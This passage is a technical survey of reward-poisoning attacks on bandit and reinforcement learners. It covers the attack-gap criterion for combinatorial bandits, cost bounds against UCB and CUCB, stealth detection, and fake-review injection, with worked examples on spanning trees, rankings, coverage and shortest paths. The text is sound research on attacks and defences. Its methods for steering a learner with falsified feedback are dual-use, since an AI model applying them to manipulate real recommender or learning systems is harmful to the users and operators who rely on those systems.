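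If the target's loss always stays at least ρ below the maximum of 1, the attacker reports a loss of 1 for every other arm and leaves the target's loss unchanged. Each play of another arm then adds at least ρ to the learner's regret in the falsified problem. The learner can make only about T^α / ρ such plays, and the attacker's total change to the losses is no larger than that. The attacker therefore needs to change less when the learner has a better regret guarantee.

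If the target's own loss can reach 1, the attacker cannot make the other arms look worse than the target, so it must also lower the target's reported loss slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. The best schedule requires a total change to the losses on the order of T^((1+α)/2), which is T^(3/4) for Exp3, the classic adversarial algorithm. Ma and Zhou show that no attack that works without knowing the algorithm can achieve a lower order.

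Low regret under attack does not guarantee protection in this setting. Ma and Zhou give an example with two arms whose losses are always 1 − 1/√T and 1. A learner that plays the second arm in every round has a regret of only √T, so an attacker could make the learner always choose that arm without violating a sublinear regret guarantee.

### A problem that resists cheap attacks

Up to this point, the attacker could make one arm look worse without affecting how any other arm looks. This changes in a linear bandit, where known features describe each arm and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features. The learner estimates the weights, which all arms share. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give an example with three arms, two features and true weights of 1 and 1:

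| Arm | Features | True mean reward | Reward if the first weight is w and the second is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| First rival | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + w |
| Second rival | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − w |

Suppose an attack succeeded while the number of altered outcomes grew sublinearly with the number of rounds. The learner would play the target in nearly every round and see mostly genuine outcomes, so it would learn that the second weight is 1. The attacker could still distort the first weight w, but lowering it to make the first rival look worse would make the second look better. The two rivals' rewards add up to 4 whatever w is, so at least one of them must look like 2 or more, twice the target's reward, and the learner would not keep playing the target.

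Without the second rival, the attack is easy. The attacker alters the first rival's outcomes to suggest w = −2, which gives that rival an apparent reward of 0.

An attack whose total change to the rewards grows sublinearly with the number of rounds can defeat every no-regret learner if and only if some false weights, within the permitted range, leave the target's reward unchanged and give every other arm a strictly lower reward. Wang and colleagues prove that when no such weights exist, even LinUCB, the standard UCB algorithm for linear bandits, resists every such attack. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has its own weight, so the attacker can always find suitable false weights if they have no lower limit.

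When an attack is possible, the attacker does not need to know the true weights. It first makes the target look best for a limited number of rounds to learn the target's true reward, then looks for suitable false weights and uses them to attack the rivals. Against LinUCB, the first stage that minimizes total manipulation lasts about √T rounds, and the total over the whole attack is on the order of T^(3/4), up to logarithms. Against Robust Phase Elimination, which is designed to tolerate corruption, the first stage has to be shorter, about T^(2/5) rounds, and the total manipulation rises to the order of T^(4/5).

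Whether an attack can succeed with little reward corruption thus depends on the problem as well as the learner. In combinatorial bandits, super arms also share parameters, since one base arm can belong to many super arms.

### Detection, fake reviews and attacks before launch

The standard model overstates what some attackers can do. A learner might notice that an arm's outcomes have changed, and a restaurant owner, for example, cannot rewrite other people's reviews.

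*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test that detects many known attacks. The learner puts a confidence interval around each average it has recorded for an arm. If an arm's intervals from different times have no point in common, the test flags the outcomes as altered. The false alarm rate stays below a chosen level.

In the two-arm example with a false alarm rate of 5%, the interval for A is about 0.60 to 0.80 after 1,000 genuine outcomes averaging 0.7. An attacker who starts at this point needs about 750 zeros to bring A's average down to 0.4. The interval is then 0.32 to 0.48, and the test raises an alarm. If the attacker instead reports 0 from the first round, A's average stays at 0 and the test raises no alarm.

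Wang and colleagues prove that an attack on UCB cannot succeed undetected with only a small total change to the outcomes if the first outcome the learner sees from the first arm is far enough above the target's mean. With the same settings, it must be 1.56 above, which is impossible for outcomes between 0 and 1. The protection therefore matters mainly where outcomes have a wide range compared with their noise. Wang and colleagues also construct randomised learners against which undetected attacks almost always succeed.

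*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that can add fake feedback but cannot alter genuine feedback. The attacker can submit a limited number of fake records, each naming an arm and a reward in the valid range. A record can name any arm, including one the learner has not just played.

In the two-arm example, adding 750 fake zeros to 1,000 genuine outcomes of A again lowers the average to 0.4 and shrinks the confidence radius, because the learner counts them as real. In the attack by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker waits until a rival has a number of observations proportional to ln T, then adds enough fake records with the lowest reward to push its average below a cautious estimate of the target's. With high probability, the learner does not return to that rival before round T. Both the number of fake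 records and their total distance from the true mean are of order ln T if the target's mean is far enough above the lowest reward.

The attacker can also inject the fake records in small batches separated by waiting periods. Zeng and colleagues tested this on ratings of ten films, with the least popular film as the target and at most ten fake records per batch. Over a million rounds, the learner chose the target 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fake records arrived at random times, it chose the target 0.02% of the time. The learner accepted every record, with no filtering or account checks. A steady supply of genuine feedback about arms the learner has not played could dilute the fake records, so that the number the attacker needs grows linearly with the number of rounds.

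All these fake records are bad reviews of rivals, but real sellers often buy good reviews for their own products. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, October 2026) explains when buying good reviews is necessary. In its setting, the learner starts with a log of past data, and the attacker can add fake records to it only before launch. The paper measures an attack by the number of fake records it adds.

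If the target's mean is well above the lowest possible reward, the attacker only needs to report falsely low rewards for the rivals, on the order of m ln T times. Near the lowest reward, this stops working because the rivals cannot look much worse than the target. In the two-arm example, where B is the target, lowering B's mean from 0.4 to 0.05 raises the limit on plays of A from 108 to about 6,900. If B's mean is 0, reporting zeros for A only makes the two arms look equal.

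The attacker must then raise the target's average by some amount ρ. This takes about ρT fake good reviews if rewards range from 0 to 1, because genuine outcomes from nearly T rounds dilute them. The attacker must also give each rival enough bad reviews to push its exploration bonus below ρ, which takes about 9σ² ln T / ρ² per rival. The total number of fake reviews is smallest when ρ is set so that there are twice as many good reviews as bad ones across all rivals.

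With ten arms, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the formula gives about 82,000 good reviews of the target and 41,000 bad reviews of its rivals. The total is sublinear in T, of order T^(2/3) (m ln T)^(1/3), but here it is still about 12% of all rounds. The paper proves that, to leading order, no attack can make UCB play such a target in every round with fewer fake records.

In its experiments, the target was *Glitter*, a film that received four stars or more in only 11 of 669 ratings. The attack made the learner choose it in every round after launch. When the attacker instead replaced other films' rewards with the lowest reward during the run, the learner still chose other films in nearly half of the one million rounds.

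### Treating every super arm as an arm

Attacks on ordinary bandits also apply to combinatorial ones if each super arm is treated as a separate arm. But the cost bound that Jun and colleagues prove is a sum over all arms except the target, and the number of super arms can grow exponentially with m. Choosing 10 of 20 items gives 184,756 super arms, and choosing 20 of 40 gives 137,846,528,820. If the learner has to try each other super arm about 100 times before abandoning it, the bound for 40 items allows for nearly 14 trillion attacked rounds. Any shorter run could end before the attack takes effect, even though the bound grows only with ln T. Theoretical work on combinatorial bandits therefore looks for attacks whose cost is sublinear in T once T exceeds a polynomial in m, K and 1/p*.

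An attacker needs less corruption against CUCB, because a false outcome for one item lowers the estimated value of every list that contains it, about two billion lists in the earlier example with 50 items. If the target list contains the item, the false outcome lowers the target's estimated value too.

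## The condition that decides whether a combinatorial problem can be attacked

An attacker who wants CUCB to keep playing a target super arm therefore has to treat two groups of base arms differently. If the attack works, the learner plays the target in almost every round and keeps observing the base arms it triggers. If each of these arms is triggered with certainty, T rounds produce nearly T outcomes per arm, and altering a sublinear number of them barely changes the average. To shift such an average by 0.1 over 100,000 rounds, the attacker would have to alter at least 10,000 outcomes.

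All other base arms produce outcomes only when the learner plays something else. This happens rarely, so the attacker can falsify all of these outcomes with few changes overall. It reports them as 0 because, with monotone rewards, no other value would make any rival look worse.

A rival may still earn a high reward from base arms it shares with the target, and hiding that reward would require too much manipulation. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, ties aside, whether a rival earns such a reward determines whether an attack can succeed with little total manipulation.

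### The attack gap

Let O(S) be the set of base arms that super arm S can trigger, and let μ⊙O(S) be the mean vector μ with every mean outside this set replaced by 0. The attack gap of S is

G(S) = r(S, μ) − max r(S′, μ⊙O(S)),

where the maximum runs over all super arms S′ other than S. This is Definition 3.5 in the paper, which uses the letter Δ. The letter G avoids confusion with the gap Δ in regret bounds. The gap of a set of targets is the largest gap of any super arm in it. When outcomes are costs, as in the spanning tree and shortest path problems, the attacker reports 1 instead of 0, and the gap is the best rival's cost minus the target's.

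Suppose there are three base arms, a, b and c, with means 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and three super arms, AB, A and C. AB triggers a and b, and its reward is the average of their outcomes. A triggers only a, C triggers only c, and the reward of each is the outcome of the base arm it triggers.

| Target | True reward | Means that stay above 0 | Best rival's reward then | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
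| AB | 0.5 | a and b | 0.8 (A) | −0.3 |
| A | 0.8 | a | 0.4 (AB) | +0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | c | 0 (A or AB) | +0.1 |

A is already the best super arm, so the attacker has little to do to make the learner play it. C is the worst, but the attacker can make the learner play it almost always, because C shares no base arm with A or AB and the attacker can make both of them look worthless. The attacker cannot do the same for AB, although AB's reward is five times C's.

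AB is a difficult target because every play of it also yields an outcome of a, which is evidence in favour of A. CUCB chooses AB over A only while b's optimistic value is at least as high as a's. In rounds with AB, the genuine outcomes of a exceed those of b by 0.6 on average. To keep the learner on AB, the attacker would have to keep making up this difference, which takes about 60,000 altered outcomes in 100,000 rounds.

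This protection depends on semi-bandit feedback. If the learner saw only the total reward, the example would be a linear bandit with a, b and c as the unknown weights. An attack could then succeed, by the criterion of Wang and colleagues, using the false weights 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Under these weights, AB still gives a reward of 0.5, while A appears to give 0.4 and C appears to give 0. The attacker would only have to lower the rewards of A and C on the rare rounds when the learner plays them. With semi-bandit feedback, the learner sees a and b separately, and their averages of 0.8 and 0.2 rule out the false weights.

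In other ways the combinatorial condition is simpler than the linear one. Because of monotonicity, the same set of false means is the attacker's best choice against every rival. It assigns 0 to every base arm the target cannot trigger, so the attacker does not have to search for values that work against all rivals.

### Attackable and unattackable

The definitions apply to learners whose regret is, with high probability, at most T^(1−γ) times a polynomial in m, K and 1/p*, for some constant γ > 0. CUCB meets this condition for any γ below 1/2. Ordinary UCB run on billions of separate super arms does not, because its regret bound grows with the number of super arms.

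By Definition 3.1, a problem is polynomially attackable with respect to a set M of target super arms if, for every such learner, there are an attack and a constant γ′ > 0 with these properties for every T ≥ T*:

- the attack alters at most T^(1−γ′) outcomes;
- with high probability, the learner plays a super arm from M in at least T − T^(1−γ′) rounds.

Under Definition 3.2, the problem is polynomially unattackable if at least one such learner resists every attack. This means that, for any constant γ′ > 0 and every T ≥ T*, the learner plays super arms from M in at most T/2 rounds, with high probability, under any attack that alters at most T^(1−γ′) outcomes.

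In both definitions, the threshold T* may grow only polynomially in m, K and 1/p*. This limit matters only for a family of problems of growing size, such as ranking 10 items out of 50, then 500, then 5,000, because in a single problem m, K and 1/p* are fixed and some polynomial is large enough for any threshold. For a family, the same polynomial must bound T* in every problem, which excludes attacks that take effect only after the learner has tried every super arm.

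By Theorem 3.6, the problem is polynomially attackable if the attack gap of M is positive and polynomially unattackable if it is negative.

### Why a positive gap lets the attacker in

The attacker picks a target S with G(S) > 0. It replaces every outcome from a base arm outside O(S) with 0 and leaves all other outcomes unchanged. The attack does not depend on the learner's algorithm.

The means now appear to the learner to be μ⊙O(S). The target's expected reward is unchanged because it depends only on base arms the target can trigger. Every other super arm appears to have an expected reward at least G(S) below the target's, so each play of one adds at least G(S) to the learner's regret in the falsified problem. A learner with regret bound R(T) can therefore play super arms other than the target at most about R(T)/G(S) times.

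Playing the target costs the attacker nothing, since all the outcomes it triggers stay genuine. Any other play triggers at most K base arms, so the total number of altered outcomes is at most

K × R(T) / G(S).

Balasubramanian and colleagues use the cruder factor m in place of K. If R(T) is a polynomial multiplied by T^(1−γ), the total number of altered outcomes falls below T^(1−γ/2) once T^(γ/2) exceeds that polynomial times m/G(S). Against a learner with regret of order √T, the attack therefore needs at most T^(3/4) altered outcomes when T is large enough.

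As in attacks on ordinary bandits, an attacker needs less corruption when the learner has a better regret guarantee. This also holds for learners built to tolerate corruption, as long as they meet the regret condition. The false outcomes look the same as genuine outcomes from a problem in which the target is best, so a learner that did not settle on the target would have high regret in that problem.

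Applying the regret guarantee to the falsified problem requires two assumptions. The first is that the guarantee covers problems in which some means are 0. This might not hold if, for example, the operator knows that no mean is below 0.3 and uses a learner whose guarantee is limited to such problems. The second is that the false observations look like those of a real problem with means μ⊙O(S). This can fail when outcomes affect which arms are triggered. For example, an attacker who erases a click in a ranked list cannot supply the outcomes that the learner would have seen further down if the user had not clicked.

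### The logarithmic cost against CUCB

CUCB's regret grows with ln T when the gaps are fixed, so the number of outcomes the attack alters grows more slowly than T^(3/4). By Corollary 3.7, this number is at most a polynomial in m, K, 1/p* and 1/G(S), multiplied by log T.

In the example with target C, the attacker reports every outcome of a and b as 0, so their averages stay at 0 and their optimistic values equal their confidence radii. Every play of AB yields an outcome of both a and b, so a always has at least as many observations as b, and its radius is never larger than b's. A therefore never looks better than AB, and the learner stops playing both once the radius of b drops below C's reward of about 0.1, which takes at most about 3 ln T / (2 × 0.01), or 150 ln T, plays.

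| Rounds | Plays of A or AB, at most about | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,036 | no guarantee |
| 100,000 | 1,727 | 1.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 2,418 | 0.02% |

If outcomes are always 0 or 1, the attacker has to alter about one outcome per play of AB, because a is 1 with probability 0.8 and b is 1 with probability 0.2. So about 2,400 false outcomes are enough to keep the learner's expected reward at 0.1 instead of 0.8 for nearly all of 10 million rounds.

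With the constant for arms that are triggered with certainty, Wang and Chen's general regret bound allows about 19,200 ln T plays of the rivals here, 128 times as many as the direct calculation does.

The size of the gap matters as much as its sign. If c had a mean of 0.001, the gap would still be positive, but the limit on plays of A and AB would rise to 1.5 million × ln T, which is more than 20 million in a run of a million rounds. The polynomial in the proof of Theorem 3.6 therefore includes 1/G(S), although Definition 3.1 includes only m, K and 1/p*. For a family of problems whose gaps shrink exponentially with m, the proof gives a threshold exponential in m.

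### Why a negative gap keeps the attacker out

To prove the other half of the theorem, Balasubramanian and colleagues need one learner that withstands every attack that alters the rewards only a little, and they show that CUCB does. Their version of CUCB has a slightly wider confidence radius, √(ln(4mt³/δ) / (2Tᵢ)), where δ sets the allowed probability of failure.

Suppose the attacker alters at most C outcomes in total, and write g for the size of the negative gap, so that G(S) = −g. The proof shows that CUCB stops playing the target S once every base arm in O(S) has at least

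T₀ = 6KBC/g + 18K²B² ln(4mT³/δ)/g²

observations, where B is the smoothness constant of the reward. The first term makes the falsified outcomes too few to shift any of these averages by more than g/(6KB). The second term limits each confidence radius to the same amount. The optimistic values of the target's base arms then lie at most g/(2KB) above their true means and at most g/(6KB) below them.

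Now compare the target with the rival S′ that earns the most under μ⊙O(S). By smoothness, the optimistic values overestimate the target's reward by at most g/2. The rival's reward under μ⊙O(S) exceeds the target's by g, and the optimistic values can underestimate that reward by at most g/6. This holds even if the attacker has reported 0 for everything outside O(S), because the rival needs only the shared base arms to earn this much. So the rival appears better by at least

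g − g/6 − g/2 = g/3,

and an exact oracle will not return the target.

Each time the learner plays the target, at least one of the target's base arms must therefore have fewer than T₀ observations. The play triggers that base arm with probability at least p*. With high probability, about 4T₀/p* such plays are enough to bring a base arm up to T₀ observations, so the learner can play the target at most 4mT₀/p* times. If C is at most T^(1−γ′), this bound is sublinear in T and falls below T/2 for large enough T. When M contains several super arms with negative gaps, the same bound applies to their combined number of plays, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between targets.

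Suppose the target in the example is AB, the run lasts T = 10 million rounds, and the attacker may alter √T, or about 3,162, outcomes. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2 million plays of AB, or 20% of the rounds. The true number is far smaller, at most about 5,900, because CUCB plays AB only if the false outcomes and the confidence radius of b together make up the 0.6 difference between a and b.

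For larger budgets, the formula is useful only in extremely long runs. If the attacker may alter T^0.9 outcomes, the formula does not bring the limit below T/2 until T reaches about 10³⁰. As in the positive case, the threshold in the proof also depends on the size of the gap.

### A gap of exactly zero

Balasubramanian and colleagues leave out the case in which the gap is 0, because either result can then occur, depending on how the learner breaks ties.

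Suppose the attacker's target is one particular order of a ranked list. Any other order of the same items earns the same reward, whatever the items' means are, so a learner may always choose a different order no matter what false outcomes it receives.

Suppose instead that c in the three-arm example has mean 0. Reporting a and b as 0 makes all three super arms appear to have zero reward. But the attacker can turn a small share ρ of c's outcomes into 1s, which makes C appear better than the others by ρ. That takes about ρT alterations, plus at most K × R(T)/ρ for the rounds in which the learner plays another super arm. With a regret bound of order √T that holds for all gaps and ρ = T^(−1/4), the total is of order T^(3/4), so a sublinear attack succeeds.

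For linear bandits, Wang and colleagues classify the zero case as unattackable. They argue that LinUCB gives rarely played arms a larger bonus than the target, so the target must look strictly better to keep being chosen. The example with c = 0 shows that this classification does not carry over to combinatorial problems.

Ties are also a problem for sets of targets. If the attacker wants ten particular items on the list in any order, M contains every order of these items. The formula compares each order with the others in M, so its gap is at most 0, even though the attacker would accept any of them. It makes more sense to compare a target only with super arms outside M. The proof still works with this change if the members of M trigger the same base arms, as different orders of one list do. If they trigger different base arms, the learner might spend many rounds on a member of M whose outcomes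 the attacker has to falsify each time.

### What the two definitions promise

A problem is attackable if an attack can succeed against every learner with the required regret guarantee, and unattackable if at least one such learner can resist attack. When a problem has a negative gap, the theorem's protection therefore applies to CUCB but may not extend to other algorithms.

An artificial learner shows how wide this difference can be. It runs CUCB with one added rule: if the first 20 outcomes of a are all 0 and the next 20 are all 1, play AB forever. If genuine outcomes are independent, this pattern has probability at most 1 in 4²⁰, about one in a trillion, whatever the mean of a. If the two runs have length ln T instead of 20, the rule adds less than 1 to the expected regret over T rounds, for any T. Yet an attacker can trigger it with at most 2 ln T false outcomes, and the learner then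 always plays AB, the super arm with the negative gap. So low regret on genuine data does not by itself protect a learner, even in a problem that counts as unattackable.

A problem would meet neither definition if the best attack on it always got the target played in 75% of rounds, which is too few for Definition 3.1 but more than the T/2 limit in Definition 3.2. "Polynomially unattackable" is therefore a stronger property than "not polynomially attackable", as Balasubramanian and colleagues point out. Their theorem shows that every problem with a positive or negative gap meets one of the two definitions, as long as the gap is not too small for the polynomial thresholds. The T/2 limit also allows more target plays than the proof for CUCB does, where their share of all rounds shrinks towards zero.

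Which super arms have a positive gap depends on the true means, which an attacker may not know.

### Why rare triggering has to appear in the definitions

Wang and Chen removed the factor 1/p* from CUCB's regret bound, so it might seem possible to remove it from the two definitions as well. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that this fails with an example of three base arms and two super arms:

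- S₁ always triggers b and triggers a with a small probability p.
- S₂ always triggers a and c.

The rewards of S₁ and S₂ are each the sum of the outcomes they trigger. The means here are 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c. The paper prints 1/2 for b, but the gap of S₁ would then be +p/2, and the example works only if the gap is negative. With 1/4, the expected reward of S₁ is 1/4 + p/2, while that of S₂ is still 1/2 after the attacker has reduced c to 0. The gap of S₁ is then p/2 − 1/4, which is negative whenever p is below 1/2, the paper's condition.

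An attacker can install S₁ for most of a finite run, even though the negative gap implies that it should not be able to. Suppose p is one in a million and the run lasts 100,000 rounds. The attacker reports 0 for both a and c whenever the learner plays S₂. After about 1,100 plays, S₂ looks worse than S₁, and the learner switches. While it plays S₁, the chance that it sees another outcome of a is below 10%. The learner therefore plays S₁ in about 99% of all rounds, and the attacker alters at most about 2,200 outcomes.

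The protection appears only in much longer runs. Over T rounds, S₁ reveals about pT outcomes of a, and the attacker must keep their average below about 1/4 although the true mean is 1/2. That takes at least about pT/4 alterations. This number grows linearly with T but exceeds √T only after 16/p² rounds, or 16 trillion.

Here m is 3 and K is 2 for every value of p, so a T* that depended only on m and K would also be the same for every p. For a small enough p, the attack would succeed in runs longer than T*, so the problem could not count as unattackable. It could not count as attackable either, because the attack on CUCB fails in the very long run. Letting T* grow with 1/p* removes the contradiction.

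The regret bound does not need this factor because a base arm that S₁ rarely triggers contributes little to the reward of S₁. An attack, however, exploits the comparison between S₁ and S₂. Base arm a contributes only p/2 to the reward of S₁ but 1/2 to that of S₂, and the learner must know the arm's mean accurately to see that S₂ is better. While the learner plays S₁, it can almost never correct a false estimate of that mean because S₁ rarely triggers the arm.

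### The same division in reinforcement learning

In each episode of reinforcement learning, a learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state at random. A policy specifies an action for each state. Balasubramanian and colleagues treat this as a combinatorial bandit when there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known. Each state-action pair is a base arm, each policy is a super arm, and an episode triggers the pairs it passes through. The attack gap of a target policy is its expected reward minus the highest expected reward another policy could earn if every pair the target policy never reaches gave a reward of 0.

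*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the division to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of given features. As in linear bandits, the attacker must search for suitable false rewards. These must leave the rewards along the target policy unchanged and make the policy's action look best, by some margin, in every state the policy reaches. The problem is attackable if the largest possible margin is positive. Otherwise it is robust, which again means that one particular learner, here the optimistic algorithm LSVI-UCB, resists the attack.

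Their definition requires the attack cost to be sublinear for all sufficiently long runs, but it sets no polynomial limit on the length needed. They count a margin of 0 as robust, but their argument for that case considers only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged. For sets of target policies, they require all members to reach the same states, much as all super arms in a target set must share the same base arms.

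They also tested whether the margin predicts the result of an attack. They took three standard control tasks, learned approximate linear descriptions of them, and attacked 100 of the resulting environments in each class for up to 20,000 episodes. Judged by the learner's final behaviour, the attack succeeded in the following shares of environments:

| Task | Environments classed as attackable | Environments classed as robust |
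|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 9% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 12% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 7% |

The learned description varied between training runs, so the same task could come out as attackable in one run and robust in another.

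## Attackability of spanning trees, rankings, coverage and shortest paths

The sign of the attack gap depends on whether any rival can beat the target when every outcome outside the target looks as bad as possible. In spanning tree, ranking and coverage problems, no rival can, whatever the true means are. In shortest path problems, a rival sometimes can, because paths between the same endpoints can have different numbers of edges.

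### Spanning trees

The attacker picks a target tree and reports a cost of 1 for every edge outside it. Any edges the target shares with another tree cost the same in both. The other tree's remaining edges each appear to cost 1, and the target has equally many remaining edges, each with a mean cost of at most 1. The target therefore never appears to cost more than the other tree, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the gap is never negative.

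The closest rival differs from the target in a single edge, which gives the exact value:

G(S) = 1 − (highest mean cost of any target edge that another edge could replace).

An edge that belongs to every spanning tree, such as the only link to some node, is not replaceable. The gap is 0 only if some replaceable target edge always costs 1.

Suppose a network of three nodes has three edges with mean costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The attacker wants the learner to choose the highest-cost tree, so it reports every outcome of the lowest-cost edge as 1.

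| Tree | True cost | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 (target) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The gap is only 0.1 (1 − 0.9) because the target contains an edge whose cost is close to the maximum.

The attack cost against CUCB is easy to bound. The oracle includes an outside edge only if its optimistic cost is no higher than that of some target edge it replaces. The outside edge's optimistic cost is 1 minus its confidence radius. With high probability, the target edge's optimistic cost is at most its true mean, which is at most 1 − G. The learner therefore uses the outside edge only while its radius is at least G, which limits it to about 3 ln T / (2G²) observations.

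In the example, that is about 1,730 observations in 100,000 rounds. Every tree except the target, which is the worst tree, contains the lowest-weight edge, so the learner plays the target in at least 98% of rounds. If outcomes are always 0 or 1, the attacker alters about 1,380 of these observations, since a fifth of the edge's outcomes are already 1. In a network with n nodes and m edges, the limit applies to each of the m − n + 1 edges outside the target.

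### Rankings

Every order of a list earns the same reward, so no single order can have a positive gap. All orders of the chosen items therefore count as one target, and only lists with at least one other item count as rivals. The attacker reports every outcome of the other items as 0. A rival list then contains at least one item that appears never to attract anyone, and its apparent reward comes only from the items it shares with the target. The best rival drops the least attractive target item. If that item has mean μⱼ, the gap is

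μⱼ × the product of (1 − μᵢ) over the other target items.

For the earlier list with means 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gap is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07. The list has an expected reward of 0.72, and the best rival appears to have one of 0.65. In a list of two or more items, the gap is positive as long as every target item attracts some users and none attracts everyone.

The gap can still be tiny. For ten items of mean 0.5, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, because the first nine items already attract nearly every user and the tenth adds little. A cost bound that divides by this gap is then about a thousand times the regret bound it is derived from.

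However, CUCB does not need to detect this small difference. Its oracle picks the items with the highest optimistic values, so an outside item makes the list only while its radius exceeds the optimistic value of some target item. With high probability, that value is at least 0.5. The learner therefore observes each outside item at most about 6 ln T times, or 69 times over 100,000 rounds. With 40 outside items, the attacker alters at most about 2,760 outcomes.

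Those few observations can take a long time to collect. If the learner sorts the list by optimistic value, an outside item that only just makes the list appears in tenth place, where a user reaches it in about 1 round out of 512. The attacker alters no outcomes in the other 511 rounds, but the learner doesn't play the target in them either. The attack can therefore alter few outcomes and still need many rounds, which is another reason the definition of attackability allows a threshold that grows with 1/p*.

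The calculation sets aside the problem that an attacker who erases a click cannot supply the outcomes further down the list.

### Coverage

In probabilistic maximum coverage, the attacker reports every outcome as 0 for pages outside the target set. Those pages then appear to attract no visitors, so any other set appears to earn only the reward of the pages it shares with the target. Removing pages from a set never raises its reward, so no other set looks better than the target.

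The best rival is the target with one page replaced by a worthless one, so the gap is the smallest loss of visitors from removing one page from the target. In the earlier example, one visitor clicks with probability 0.1 on the first page and 0.2 on the second, and the two pages together give a reward of 0.28. Removing the first page lowers the reward to 0.2 and removing the second lowers it to 0.1, so the gap is 0.28 − 0.2 = 0.08.

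The first page earns 0.1 on its own but adds only 0.08 to the second. This is an example of submodularity, which means that a page adds at least as much to a set as to any larger set containing it. If S is the target, every page in S therefore adds at least G(S) to any selection of the other target pages. The behaviour of the usual oracle depends on this fact, though the sign of the gap does not.

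### Approximate oracles

The theorem on the attack gap assumes an exact oracle, and no efficient exact oracle is known for coverage. Balasubramanian and colleagues give a simple reason why no general theorem can hold for approximate oracles. If we change an (α, β)-approximation oracle so that it picks a random super arm with probability ε and works as before otherwise, it still reaches a fraction α of the optimal reward with probability at least β − ε. The new oracle is therefore also an approximate oracle, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

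A learner with this oracle plays a random super arm in a fraction ε of rounds, regardless of the outcomes it has observed. If ε is 0.01, the attacker cannot influence the learner's choice in about 1,000 of 100,000 rounds. This number grows linearly with T, so no attack can make the learner play the target in all but a sublinear number of rounds.

Balasubramanian and colleagues call such a problem unattackable. When ε is small, their definitions support only the weaker claim that it is not attackable, because the attacker may still get the target played in nearly 99% of rounds, far above the T/2 limit for an unattackable problem. The result depends on a detail of the oracle, so each combination of problem, learner and oracle needs its own analysis.

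They carry out this analysis for coverage with the greedy oracle. It starts with no pages, adds the page that brings the most new visitors, and repeats this until it has k pages. Greedy selection can miss the best set even when it knows every mean. Suppose k is 2 and there are six visitors, who always click on the pages listed here and on no others:

| Page | Visitors who click |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
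| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The greedy oracle first picks page C, which reaches four visitors. Adding A or B then reaches only one more, for a total of five. A and B together would reach all six.

Now suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose the pair A and B, and reports every click on C as no click. Once C's optimistic values have fallen far enough, the approximate greedy oracle picks A and then B. In this case, the learner earns more than it would without the attack.

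The proof shows that the same happens for every target with a positive gap G. Suppose the greedy oracle has chosen only target pages so far and is about to add a non-target page, and that every edge of the pages involved has a confidence radius of at most G/(4m).

1. All observed outcomes of the outside page are 0, so the optimistic values of its edges equal their radii. It has at most m edges, so it appears to add at most m × G/(4m) = G/4 visitors.
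2. By submodularity, any target page not yet chosen truly adds at least G visitors. The optimistic values overstate the reward of the pages already chosen by at most 2m × G/(4m) = G/2, and they do not understate the reward of the larger set. The target page therefore appears to add at least G/2.

The greedy oracle would then prefer the target page, which contradicts the assumption. It can thus pick an outside page only if the learner has observed some edge of the chosen pages fewer than 8m² ln(4mT³/δ) / G² times, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. In coverage problems, playing a page always reveals the outcomes of all its edges, so each such round adds an observation of that edge. With m edges and at most m altered outcomes per round, the attacker alters at most

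8m⁴ ln(4mT³/δ) / G²

outcomes in total.

The bound grows only logarithmically with T, more slowly than the definition of attackability requires, but the factor m⁴ makes it useless for networks of realistic size. For 7,052 edges, a gap of one visitor and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 9 × 10¹⁷ altered outcomes in 100,000 rounds, while the learner could observe at most 7 × 10⁸ outcomes in that time. The bound falls below √T only after about 10³⁷ rounds.

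### Shortest paths

A rival path with few edges can have a lower total cost than the target path even if the attacker reports the highest possible cost for each of the rival's edges. Suppose the target has four edges with a mean cost of 0.9 each, and the only rival has two edges, neither shared with the target. The target's total cost is 3.6, while the rival's reported total is at most 2. The gap is −1.6, so the learner will not stay with the target.

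Whether a long path is a possible target depends on its cost as well as its number of edges:

| Mean cost of each target edge | True cost of the target | Highest apparent cost of the rival | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 2 | −1.6 |

If the rival shares some edges with the target, only the edges they don't share affect the gap. The gap is positive if, for every rival, the number of edges found only in the rival is larger than the total true cost of the edges found only in the target. A target path with the fewest possible edges therefore never has a negative gap, however high its cost, because every rival has at least as many unshared edges as the target and each target edge costs at most 1.

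To keep the learner on the target in the last row of the table, the attacker would have to make the target's cost appear 1.6 lower in almost every round. If outcomes are always 0 or 1, the attacker would have to falsify about 160,000 of the 400,000 outcomes that the target produces in 100,000 rounds.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found a path of this kind in data from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The shortest path runs through nodes s, a, b, e and t, and the target path through s, a, b, c, d and t. After b, the target path has three edges with a total cost above 2, while the shortest path has only two edges. Even if the attacker reports a cost of 1 for each of those two edges, their total is still lower than that of the three target edges.

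### Policies in reinforcement learning

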